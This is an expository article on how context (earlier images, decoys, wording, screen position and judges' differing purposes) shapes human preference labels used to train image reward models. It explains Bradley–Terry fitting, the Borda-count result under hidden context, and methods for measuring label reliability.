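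An attractive face might make the next one look better, or people might just tend to press the same key twice. In a second experiment, Taubert and colleagues turned half the pictures upside down, which disrupts how people perceive faces but leaves the response keys the same. An attractive face raised the share of "attractive" answers for the next face by about nine percentage points when both had the same orientation, and by about four points when the orientation changed. The difference suggests that part of the effect is perceptual, while the remaining four points could be habit.

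Critics had attributed such effects mostly to habit. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* reports that they also occur when people rate unfamiliar faces by adjusting a bar instead of pressing keys, so simple key repetition is a less likely explanation. But the effect may not extend to every kind of picture. When Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg (2016) mixed men's and women's faces in *Serial Dependency in Face Attractiveness Perception*, they found the effect only between consecutive faces of the same sex.

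There is evidence that the preceding image does not affect how people rate photos of scenery. In an experiment in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, 51 people rated the beauty of 75 sunset photos, then rated them again in either the same order or a scrambled one. If the preceding photo affected ratings, the two sets of ratings should have differed more when the order was scrambled. The differences had a standard deviation of 1.312 with the order unchanged and 1.310 with it scrambled, so people did change their ratings, but changing the preceding photo had no measurable effect. Sunset photos are arguably closer to generated images than faces shown for a third of a second are.

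An earlier image's influence cancels out, as a rater's harshness does, if it affects both images on the next screen equally. It matters when it favours one of them, for example because only that image resembles the earlier one. Habit could also matter if the winner stays on the left and a new image replaces the one on the right, because a user who tends to click the same side again will keep choosing the old winner.

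It's not always obvious whether the reward should reflect the influence of images the judge saw earlier. Someone who has just seen fifty glossy portraits may sincerely prefer a rough sketch, but most people who later use the generator won't have seen those portraits.

### A third image on the screen

Some judges, such as ImageReward's annotators and Midjourney's users, see more than two images at once. Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing one image over another shouldn't depend on which other images are shown. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* also describes a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option can reduce an existing option's votes but never increase them.

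In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023), people's choices between pictures of olive oil bottles broke both rules. About 1,500 people imagined shopping for oil. Some saw a big, expensive bottle and a small, cheap one, both full, and 42.5% of them picked the big one. Others also saw a second big bottle at the same price but with less oil. Hardly anyone picked that bottle, yet the full big bottle's share rose to 69.9%. Adding an underfilled small bottle instead raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. Psychologists call the inferior option a decoy. It makes the similar but better option look good by comparison.

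Before that study, there was good reason to doubt that decoys worked with pictures at all. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with things people could see, taste or otherwise judge without numbers, and found no decoy effect in any of them. They also failed to replicate several earlier successes. In one follow-up, people chose between televisions that varied in price and picture quality. When quality was given as a number, adding a poor television raised the share of a similar but better one from 33% to 57%. When people saw a sample picture instead, the better television's share fell from 53% to 35%, though this could have been chance (p = 0.07). With 4,033 people, the decoy again had an effect when quality was a number, but made no difference when people saw pictures.

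Brendl and colleagues think the kind of difference matters. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, so a decoy can make an amount look larger. They can't see one colour or typeface as twice another. With differences of that sort, decoys hurt the option they resembled:

| Choice | What the decoy was like | Similar option's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
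| Big bottle of oil | Same size, less oil | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| Scarf fabric | Similar but less liked | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Company logo | Same typeface, uneven spacing | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Arrow sign | Similar colours, distorted arrow | 40.3% | 31.5% |

The scarf result is the weakest, because the researchers had to exclude hundreds of people who liked the decoy at least as much as the scarf it resembled. In the logo and sign experiments, fewer than 2% of those who saw the decoy chose it. A badly made logo apparently lowered people's opinion of a good logo in the same typeface.

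This explanation doesn't settle the conflict with the television studies, since picture quality is also a matter of degree. Brendl and colleagues even found a strong decoy effect when people compared real photo prints that differed in size and sharpness. A large, less sharp print won 56.9% of choices beside an even blurrier large one, but only 28.4% when the decoy was a small print. So the size and direction of the effect seem hard to predict for a new set of images. If generated images behave like the logos, a good watercolour hedgehog could lose votes because the set also contains a malformed one, and pairs taken from a ranking of the whole set would include that loss.

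A poor third image might also make people more sensitive to the difference between the other two without favouring a particular style. In *Facial attractiveness choices predicted by divisive normalization* (Furl, 2016), 40 people rated faces one at a time, then chose the most attractive of three in 200 trials. Each trial combined two of a person's favourites with a face they had rated low. The lower they had rated the third face, the more often they picked the favourite they had rated higher. The effect was small, about five percentage points between the best and worst of ten such faces.

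Furl suggests that the brain divides each option's value by the total on display. If two faces are worth 3 and 2 and a third is worth 1, the first two have shares of 3/6 and 2/6, a difference of 0.17. If the third is worth 0, their shares are 3/5 and 2/5, a difference of 0.20. Other experiments have found the opposite effect, where a better third option makes it easier to choose between the other two. *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual’s style* reports that the direction of the effect depends on whether a person adds or multiplies an option's good points.

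Showing only two images avoids all of this, but each image still affects how people judge the other. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw maps of two electoral districts and picked the more compact one. District A beat B every time, and B beat C 67% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should then have beaten C almost always, but it won only 70% of the time. Bower and Balzano argue that people look mainly at whatever differs most between the two items. In pairs that included A, the dents in the outline stood out. B and C were similar in that respect, so people had to weigh everything else. Similarly, a hedgehog image might lose to one opponent because of its extra paw and beat another because of its colours. Holding the prompt, purpose and layout fixed doesn't prevent this, because the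 opponent is one of the images being compared, not part of the context.

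## When does context only add noise, and when does it bias the reward?

Context only adds noise when it makes choices less reliable without favouring any kind of image, and more data can largely make up for this. When context favours one kind of image, it biases the reward, and more data only makes the biased reward look more certain. The reward can also rank images badly when no judge makes a mistake, because the judges want the images for different purposes.

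### Random flips

Suppose 80% of people prefer hedgehog A to hedgehog B, but one label in five is wrong for reasons unrelated to the images. A wins in the data if the judge prefers A and the label is right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if the judge prefers B and the label is wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so A wins 68% of the comparisons. The fitted gap between the scores falls from log(80/20) = 1.39 to log(68/32) = 0.75, but A still has the higher score.

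For any true preference p and flip rate ε, the formula is

share of wins in the data = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipped labels move every pair's observed preference rate toward 50%, but never past it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Anyone who knew the flip rate could recover the original preference rate. With 20% of labels flipped, an observed rate of 0.68 gives an original rate of (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), a method for training language models on noisy comparisons, assumes a known flip rate but in practice tunes it by cross-validation.

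Random flips mainly increase the amount of data needed. It takes about 7 labels to put A's share two standard errors above one half if none are flipped, and about 27 if a fifth are.

Careless clicking has the same effect when software randomises which image appears on the left. If 40% of the labels come from people who always press the left key, those labels favour A half the time. A then wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% of the comparisons, which is again 68%.

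It's much harder to say which individual labels are wrong. A vote for B might be a slip, but it might also come from someone who likes B. Suppose someone knows that 80% of people prefer A, sees one label, and has to guess whether it is a flip. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) derives a formula for the error rate of the best possible guess. If flips and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, that guess is wrong 20% of the time.

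### A push toward one kind of image

Now suppose A is better by 0.4 on the logistic scale, so it should win σ(0.4) = 59.9% of the time. In half the judgements, something in the context adds 1.0 to B's score. For example, half the judges might read a question that stresses visual polish, and B might be the more polished image. In those judgements the difference is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and A wins 35.4% of the time. Overall, A wins about 47.7% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.09.

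With 100 labels, B gets more votes than A about 64% of the time, so a small study might still get the order right by luck. With 1,000 labels, B gets more votes about 93% of the time, and with 10,000, almost always.

The context biases the reward here because its push always favours B. If the context instead added 1.0 to whichever image was on the left, and software randomised the sides, A would win 80.2% of the time on the left and 35.4% on the right. A would then win 57.8% of the time on average and stay in front, even though this push affects every judgement instead of half of them. If the context adds the same amount to both images, as a frame constant does, that amount cancels.

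Close pairs are the easiest to reverse. A push of 1.0 in half the judgements reverses any pair in which the better image leads by less than 0.5, meaning it would otherwise win less than 62% of the time. A push of 1.0 is large but does occur. On this scale, the underfilled bottle in the olive-oil experiment by Brendl and colleagues added about 1.1 to the full big bottle, and the badly made logo subtracted about 0.4 from the similar logo.

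B's lead is an error if the push comes from framing, such as the question's wording. But if half the users want a glossy poster and B really is worth 1.0 more to them, B is better on average by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the reward is about right.

A good fit doesn't rule out this kind of bias. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds of a choice as the true difference in value times the judge's attention, plus a default tendency unrelated to careful evaluation. Suppose attention is the same for every pair, and the default adds a fixed bonus to each image based on some feature, such as a familiar format. Bradley–Terry scores then reproduce the choices exactly, but each score includes the bonus. The scores put a pair in the wrong order whenever the difference in bonuses outweighs the true difference. New comparisons from the same source include the same bonus, so the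 reward model would predict those well too.

### Errors that depend on what the judge sees

Some labelling errors are more common for some pairs than for others, which places them between random flips and a constant bias. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studied such errors in simulated control tasks, not with images. A program compared two clips of a simulated robot's behaviour and chose the one with the higher true reward. Li and colleagues then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either uniformly at random or according to features of the clips. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train the robot.

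For HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, the robot's average final scores over five runs were:

| Which labels were wrong | 10% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 309 |
| Mostly those for similar clips | 585 | 270 |
| Those for clips the reward model scored almost equally | 550 | 2 |
| A mix of the last two kinds | 562 | 0.04 |

With 10% of labels wrong, patterned errors led to a lower score than random ones in 83% of the combinations of task and error type. But the differences were often small compared with the spread between runs, and sometimes random errors led to the lower score. In a walking task with 40% of labels wrong, the robot's average score was 360 when the errors fell mostly on similar clips and 120 when they were random.

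These runs used RIME, a training method designed to find and correct wrong labels. It treats labels as suspect if they conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions. If the model scores two clips almost equally, neither possible label conflicts much with its prediction, so a wrong label is hard to catch. In 94% of HalfCheetah cases, RIME was not the best of the four methods tested, even though the other three had no explicit way to handle wrong labels.

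Errors on nearly identical pairs can be fairly harmless. In another experiment, a small version of Qwen compared images from a task in which a cart balances a pole, and got 45.8% of the labels wrong, almost as many as guessing would. Yet the cart scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of Qwen's mistakes involved similar images, so the reward model could still learn from the pairs that clearly differed. A larger Qwen model got only 7% of the labels wrong, but its errors did more harm than the same number of random ones, though this result comes from a single run.

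A judge who struggles to choose between similar hedgehog images is therefore a smaller problem than you would expect from the error rate. But most of the errors Li and colleagues tested don't consistently favour one kind of clip, so we can learn little from their experiments about the effect of a constant bias toward polished images.

### Two purposes and three images

Suppose A is a bold cartoon hedgehog, B a quiet watercolour, and C a duller watercolour. People choosing a T-shirt graphic make 60% of the judgements and rank the images A, B, C from best to worst. People choosing a phone wallpaper make the other 40% and rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses carefully, but the dataset doesn't record what each choice was for.

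A beats B in 60% of judgements and also beats C in 60%, so A wins both of its contests. B beats C every time. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the average win shares are:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

A Bradley–Terry fit to these choices gives B a score of 0.31, A a score of 0 and C a score of −1.24. It predicts the wrong winner for A against B:

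| Pair | Share in the data | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Without C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A leads by log(60/40) = 0.41. C is nobody's first choice, but its presence determines which of the other two gets the higher score. Including C helps B more than A because everyone prefers B to C, while only the shirt group prefers A to C.

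### Why the fit follows the Borda count

The average win share used here is the Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting theorist. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context always ranks options by their Borda counts, under these conditions:

- there are unlimited data;
- judges compare every pair equally often;
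- each option can have any score, independently of the others.

The result also holds with a standard penalty on large scores. Under these conditions, r(A) > r(B) exactly when A's Borda count is higher than B's.

The proof starts from the best fit, where the upward pushes from an image's wins cancel the downward pushes from its losses. This means that for every image A

average over opponents C of σ(r(A) − r(C)) = average over opponents C of the share of judgements in which A beats C

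The left side is the win share the model predicts for A, and the right side is A's share in the data. The fit therefore matches every image's average win share, even if it gets every pair wrong. In the hedgehog table, the predictions for A are 42% and 78%, which average 60%, matching A's share in the data.

We still need to show that a higher share means a higher score. The proof is simplest if we also count a tie between each image and itself, which doesn't change the order. All images then face the same opponents, so the one with the higher score must have the higher predicted share. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to Zermelo, who assumed that choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers judges with conflicting purposes.

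The theorem explains why random flips are fairly harmless when judges compare all pairs equally often. The flips shrink every average win share toward one half by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

### When the conditions fail

In real datasets, judges rarely compare every pair equally often. In the example with A, B and C, if judges compare A with B twice as often as either of the other two pairs, A and B get equal scores. If they compare A with B more often than that, A scores higher. The same people with the same tastes can therefore produce either order, depending on how often they compare each pair. In the Pick-a-Pic app, the winner stays on screen, so the pairs people see also depend on their earlier choices.

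Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe how the fit generally approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that judges compare more often. When no set of scores can reproduce those probabilities, some error remains however much data there is. In their simulations, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't.

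When some pairs are compared more often than others, even random label flips can reverse the order of two images. Suppose image W beats Y 95% of the time, or 19 to 1. Image X beats Z 80% of the time, and Z beats Y 80% of the time, so the formula puts X ahead of Y at 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. W is therefore slightly better than X. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, W's 95% becomes 77%, or 3.3 to 1. Each 80% becomes 68%, or 2.1 to 1, which puts X ahead of Y at 4.5 to 1. The fitted reward now ranks X above W, and more comparisons of the same three pairs won't change that. Comparing all the pairs equally often would restore the right order.

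Near-duplicates also affect the result. Suppose the pool with A, B and C gains a slightly worse copy of A, which everyone ranks just below A. A's average win share rises to 73% and B's falls to 60%, so A leads again. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a copy of an existing option should leave the learned reward unchanged. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard Bradley–Terry training fails a version of this requirement for near-copies. Image generators often make several very similar pictures for one prompt, so the number of near-copies in the pool depends on the generator rather than on anyone's taste.

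Cleaning the labels first can change the rule that ranks the options. If developers replace each pair's votes with the majority choice, the fit ranks options by how many others they beat by majority vote, as Halpern and colleagues note, and A comes first. A stricter filter, like HPDv3's requirement of about 90% agreement, would keep only the comparison between B and C. A's score would then depend entirely on how the reward model scores similar images.

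Finally, a real reward model can't give every image an independent score, because one network with shared weights scores them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that a simpler reward model, which scores each option by a weighted sum of its features, can rank one option below another even when every judge prefers the first. This happens because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons get this one wrong. The Borda count is therefore a guide to what training aims at, but it doesn't exactly describe what a large network learns.

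### When the Borda count departs from average utility

A developer might want the reward to reflect average utility, or how much people value an image on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks images in the same order as average utility if hidden context shifts each image's value by a random amount that averages zero. Their proof assumes that the shifts are independent and come from the same distribution, which can't be too unusual. The simplest version of Thurstone's model meets these conditions.

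Mixed purposes don't meet this condition, because the shifts in value are neither independent nor alike. For example, switching from shirts to wallpaper makes the bold cartoon less valuable and may make both watercolours more valuable.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. For each purpose, it uses only the share of the other images that an image beats. The shirt group gives A a share of 1, B one half and C 0, while the wallpaper group gives B 1, C one half and A 0. Weighting the groups by 60% and 40% gives the same 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 as before. But those rankings are compatible with very different values:

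| Values of A, B, C for shirts | Values of A, B, C for wallpaper | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

B is much better on average in the first row, and A is in the second. If people always choose the image they value more, both rows produce the same choices, so the reward ranks B first in both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the risk with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, but the information is extremely valuable to the few who need the grant. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it has higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, so giving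 more weight to strong preferences isn't always safer.

The fitted reward can rank options in the wrong order even if the majority always prefers the option with higher average utility. In another of their examples, option A is worth 10 to 60% of judges and 0 to the rest, option B is worth 3 to 90% of judges and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority picks the option with the higher average in every pair. But A's average win share is 60% and B's is 65%, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

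A better training method can't solve this with the same labels. Suppose half the judges value B 3 points more than A, and the other half value it 1 point less. B is then 1 point better on average. Now suppose the first half value B only 1 point more, and the other half value it 3 points less. A is then 1 point better on average. Judges split 50–50 between A and B in both cases, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the labels.

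Random variation in people's choices doesn't generally solve the problem either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, average reward can't be recovered when there are two or more types of user whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with their preferences. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), it also can't be recovered when each user makes only one comparison, but repeated comparisons by the same user for the same task carry information about how strong that user's preference is. HPDv2's labels can't be used this way because they are anonymous and so can't be grouped by user.

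### Compromises nobody wanted

Halpern and colleagues describe a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen with two simulated coffee drinkers. One likes coffee iced and the other likes it hot. In each comparison, a randomly chosen drinker picks between two cups at random temperatures, and the data don't record who chose. A model trained on the choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker enjoys.

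They found the same problem with text. One simulated judge preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, and a language model trained on both judges' choices produced many medium-length sentences. When a single judge liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. So the problem came from treating two judges as one, not from the variety of tastes. If shirt and wallpaper judges want opposite things from a hedgehog picture, a reward model could favour one that is only moderately good for either use.

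The Borda count doesn't always favour the compromise option. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with three options, one of which is never the best for any single query but has the highest utility overall. That option has a Borda total of 3 and loses to another with 4.

Judges who share the same preferences can also produce win shares close to those of the shirt and wallpaper judges. In an example from Xing, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 for everyone, but judges often overlook what makes A better. For instance, A might have correctly drawn paws, which are easy to miss in a quick comparison. With one choice of numbers, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time. B's average win share is 64% and A's is 60%, so B again gets the highest reward, even though everyone would choose A if they looked carefully. We can't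 tell from the choices alone whether the judges wanted different things or missed the same detail.

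## How can one measure how much of a label comes from context?

Researchers can't tell from a single click why the judge made it. They have to collect the same judgement again with one thing changed: the judge, the day, the side each image appears on, or the wording of the question. Each repeat can expose only the influences that differ between the two judgements.

| What changes | What different answers can reveal | What the check misses |
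|---|---|---|
| The judge | Slips; differences in taste or purpose | Anything that pushes all judges the same way |
| The day | Slips; shifting moods and standards | A judge's lasting habits or lasting misreading of the question |
| The sides | A pull toward one position | Everything that stays the same when the images swap places |
| The wording | A pull from particular words | Any pull that both wordings share |

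### Agreement between judges

The agreement rate is how often two judgements of the same pair pick the same image. It is 50% when people flip coins, and it rises slowly from there. If a share p of people prefer A, two people chosen at random agree when both pick A or both pick B:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A clear majority can prefer one image even when the agreement rate is low. In the hedgehog pair, for example, 73% of people prefer A, but two people chosen at random agree only 61% of the time.

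Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 40 prompts, which gave 778 pairs. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs on average, and two researchers on 71.2%. If every pair were equally hard, these rates would correspond to splits of about 78–22 and 83–17 on each pair. The gap is only weak evidence that the researchers, who had written the guide, applied its rules more uniformly, because the figures varied by ±5.6 points for annotators and ±11.1 for researchers. The ImageReward model agreed with annotators 65.3% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

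Agreement depends heavily on which images people compare. In the HPDv2 test set, where ten people ranked each group of images, Wu and colleagues calculated a separate agreement rate for each pair of generators. The rate was 61.6% for FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, two early generators of similar quality, and 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE. The instructions were the same in both cases. A team could raise its dataset's agreement rate by adding more pairs in which one image is clearly better, so we can't tell from the rates for HPDv2 and ImageReward which team had the more careful judges.

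Some pairs are so close that people would disagree about them in any context. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) groups Pick-a-Pic's choices by prompt and by the two generators that made the images, and finds that 14.2% of these match-ups are near-ties. If people split 52–48, it takes about 2,500 judgements to put the leader's share two standard errors above one half.

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, which AI models had generated from written descriptions. Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time. That is about a quarter of the way from chance agreement (50%) to perfect agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.248. Agreement averaged 72% for forms, but only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players and a few other types.

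The designers also marked each winner as "better" or "much better". Two designers chose the same one of the four possible answers only 38.6% of the time. One designer chose "better" over "much better" in 6% of judgements and another did so in 99.5%, so "much better" often reflects the designer more than the screen. Asking how strong a preference is brings back the calibration problem that comparisons were meant to avoid.

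Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in one place. Some thought dark themes looked premium, while others trusted light ones more. The designers could see their earlier choices while writing, so they may have been justifying clicks they no longer remembered making. But Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's other choices better than a model trained on 20 times as many choices from the whole group. Random slips couldn't produce that advantage, so at least some of the disagreement comes from lasting personal taste.

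### When everyone is pushed the same way

Context can push all judges the same way and so raise agreement, which means high agreement doesn't show that context had little effect. Suppose 60% of people prefer hedgehog A to hedgehog B, so two people agree 52% of the time. Now suppose the question stresses polish, and this adds 2.0 to B's score for every judge on the logistic scale. Only 17% of judges then choose A, and two judges agree 72% of the time. The labels look much more reliable, but most of them now favour B, even though most people prefer A.

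A weaker bias can lower agreement. If the question added only 0.4 to B's score, people would split about evenly and agree half the time. The agreement rate can therefore rise or fall when a bias appears, and a team that collected labels under only one question would have no second rate to compare it with.

Annotators can also agree because they are lazy. Those whom *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* identified as always answering "left" would have agreed with each other on every pair shown in the same layout. Careful annotators can agree because they follow the same written rules. In the example of the hedgehog with two hats, judges following the ImageReward guide and judges following the HPDv2 guide could each reach 100% agreement within their own group, but on opposite labels.

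### The same judge on another day

When two people disagree, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have made a mistake. Asking each person again helps tell which. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of written chatbot answers, ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks their usual favourite four times out of five would be expected to repeat their choice at that rate, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

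Retest agreement limits how much agreement we can expect between people. If everyone had the same taste and was this inconsistent, two people would agree 68% of the time, the same as the retest rate. If they agree less often than that, the gap comes from lasting differences between judges.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports this comparison for faces that people rated twice. For the gender of unfamiliar faces, a person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 on average, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in those ratings was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so people's individual standards differed much more.

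*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* describes a fuller method, which also uses two sessions. It divides the variation in ratings into several parts:

- shared taste, meaning that everyone tends to like some images more than others;
- private taste, meaning that a particular judge likes particular images more or less than others do, in both sessions;
- changes between sessions, including changes in how everyone sees a particular image;
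- whatever remains, which includes slips.

If researchers changed the wording between sessions, the third part would include the new wording's effect on everyone's view of particular images, along with the effects of anything else that changed between the two dates. The second part can include hidden context. For example, a judge who always imagines a phone wallpaper will give consistent answers that differ from everyone else's, and the calculation will count that difference as private taste.

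Answers can also change because the judge has learned something. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a representative of a Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision rated generated images from 1 to 5 on how well they portrayed the community, then rated some of them again six months later. The two sets of ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Most changes were by one point.

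The researchers concluded from some of the changed ratings that the rater had become more discerning. Several scores fell after the rater noticed something wrong, such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The second round was also shorter, which may have left more time for each image. It is plausible that part of the disagreement came from better judgement rather than random error, but the researchers reached this interpretation after the fact, from one person's ratings.

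### Do comparisons make judges more consistent?

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had the same experts judge the same Chinese paintings in two ways. The study covered three kinds of painting, with 50 paintings and five experts for each kind. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They also compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of each kind, with ties allowed. The researchers used Elo to turn each expert's comparisons into a ranking.

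| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W: how alike the five experts' rankings are, from 0 to 1 | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the group | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Share of high, medium and low triplets in the expected order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Average match between one expert's ranking and the group's | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Comparisons did better on every measure. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons for every rating it received, which could explain the difference. But Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when both methods had the same number of judgements. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

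Comparisons remove differences in how the experts use the scale, but not influences they share. If all five experts had learned to admire the same school of painting, both of their sets of rankings would agree more.

Comparing images isn't always easier than rating them. *Measuring Preferred Representation* used ratings because the community representatives struggled to compare different kinds of failure. For example, one image might show a disabled person as childlike, and another might leave out the disability altogether. The representatives considered both equally bad and couldn't say consistently which was worse.

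### Swapped sides and other wordings

Side-swapping is easiest with AI judges, since they can judge the same pair in both orders without remembering it. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tests several of them on 729 pairs for which human annotators had picked a winner. One AI judge picked the image the annotators chose 86.6% of the time when that image came first and 45.1% when it came second. For the least affected judge, the figures were 68.4% and 61.0%. When the order was random, both judges matched the annotators about 65% of the time, so their accuracy scores did not show that order affected one judge much more than the other.

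A person might recognise the pair and repeat the earlier answer, so it is safer to show each order to different people. Software assigns the sides at random and records them, and the researchers compare how often people choose A when it is on the left with how often they choose it when it is on the right. They should do this for each image, or at least for each judge, because opposite habits can cancel out in the overall share of left clicks.

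A team can also measure position bias with questions that have a known answer. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*, some of the pages shown to reviewers included the reference image itself among the options, so reviewers should always have chosen it. Their accuracy still depended on its position in the row. Most errors occurred when the option they chose looked very similar to the reference. Questions of taste have no known answer, but a team could use obvious pairs, such as a clean image beside a damaged copy, to catch judges who click without looking.

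Wording is harder to test because rewording a question may change its meaning. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) warns that wording can greatly affect labels, and describes a pilot with two designs. Annotators judged an image's general quality in one, and whether it looked AI-generated or real in the other. A watercolour of a hedgehog could reasonably score well on quality and badly on looking real. That difference wouldn't be a framing effect, because the annotators would be answering different questions.

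To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need to ask two questions that have the same meaning. For example, they could randomly assign some judges to answer "Which image is better?" and others to answer "Which image is worse?" If 70% of the first group choose image A as better, about 30% of the second group should choose it as worse. A larger or smaller share would show that the wording matters, but not which question gives the more accurate answer.

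### What economists mean by a frame

Economists have studied what choices reveal when irrelevant details affect them. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe each choice by the set of options, A, and the frame, f. They use "frame" only for information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of names on a ballot.

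Salant and Rubinstein illustrate the limit of their definition of a frame with a matchmaker who chooses a man for a particular woman. The best match may depend on the woman, so she isn't part of the frame. Similarly, an image's prompt and purpose are part of the context but not part of a frame in this sense, because they should affect the choice.

Much of the information in a choice can be lost if nobody records the frame. In one example, a person multiplies each option's value by the number of advertisements for it and picks the option with the highest product. With enough advertising, any option can be chosen. Someone who doesn't see the advertisements and knows only which options the person has ever chosen learns nothing about the person's values.

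As another example, suppose hurried judges notice only the more eye-catching image and pick it, while unhurried judges look at both and pick the one they like better. An image wins with both groups only if it is both more eye-catching and better liked. Salant and Rubinstein show that an observer can't distinguish attention from preference using only a record of which options people ever choose, because the two play identical roles in that record.

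How often each image wins isn't enough to tell how much of a label comes from context. If A wins 70% of the time, perhaps 70% of judges were hurried and chose A because it was more eye-catching, or perhaps 70% were unhurried and chose A because they liked it better. Recording how long each judge took would help distinguish these explanations.

### Recovering preferences from two layouts

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn more when the frame is known, even if each person chooses only once. Suppose software assigns the sides at random. Hedgehog A wins 70% of the time on the left and 50% of the time on the right. If position only ever pulls people toward the left, we can divide the judges into three groups:

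1. When A is on the right, 50% pick it. The pull was against A, so these people would pick A on either side.
2. When A is on the left, 30% pick B. The pull was against B, so these people would pick B on either side.
3. The remaining 20% pick whichever image is on the left.

Of the 80% who choose consistently, 50 / 80 = 62.5% prefer A. Pooling the two layouts gives A 60%, because the people who follow the side split evenly and move the result toward one half. We know how many people follow the side, but not which ones.

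The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The side doesn't change which image people actually want.
- The people who see A on the left are like those who see it on the right, which random assignment ensures on average.
- People who would pick the same image on either side prefer that image.
- Nobody is drawn to the right.

The third assumption rules out mistakes, so if a judge would misread the prompt in both layouts, the method counts the resulting choice as a preference. A Bradley–Terry model with a fixed bonus for the left image instead assumes that everyone's choices are partly random and equally biased toward the left. Under this model, A would win an estimated 60.4% of the time without the bias. The same data therefore give different estimates depending on why one assumes people's choices vary.

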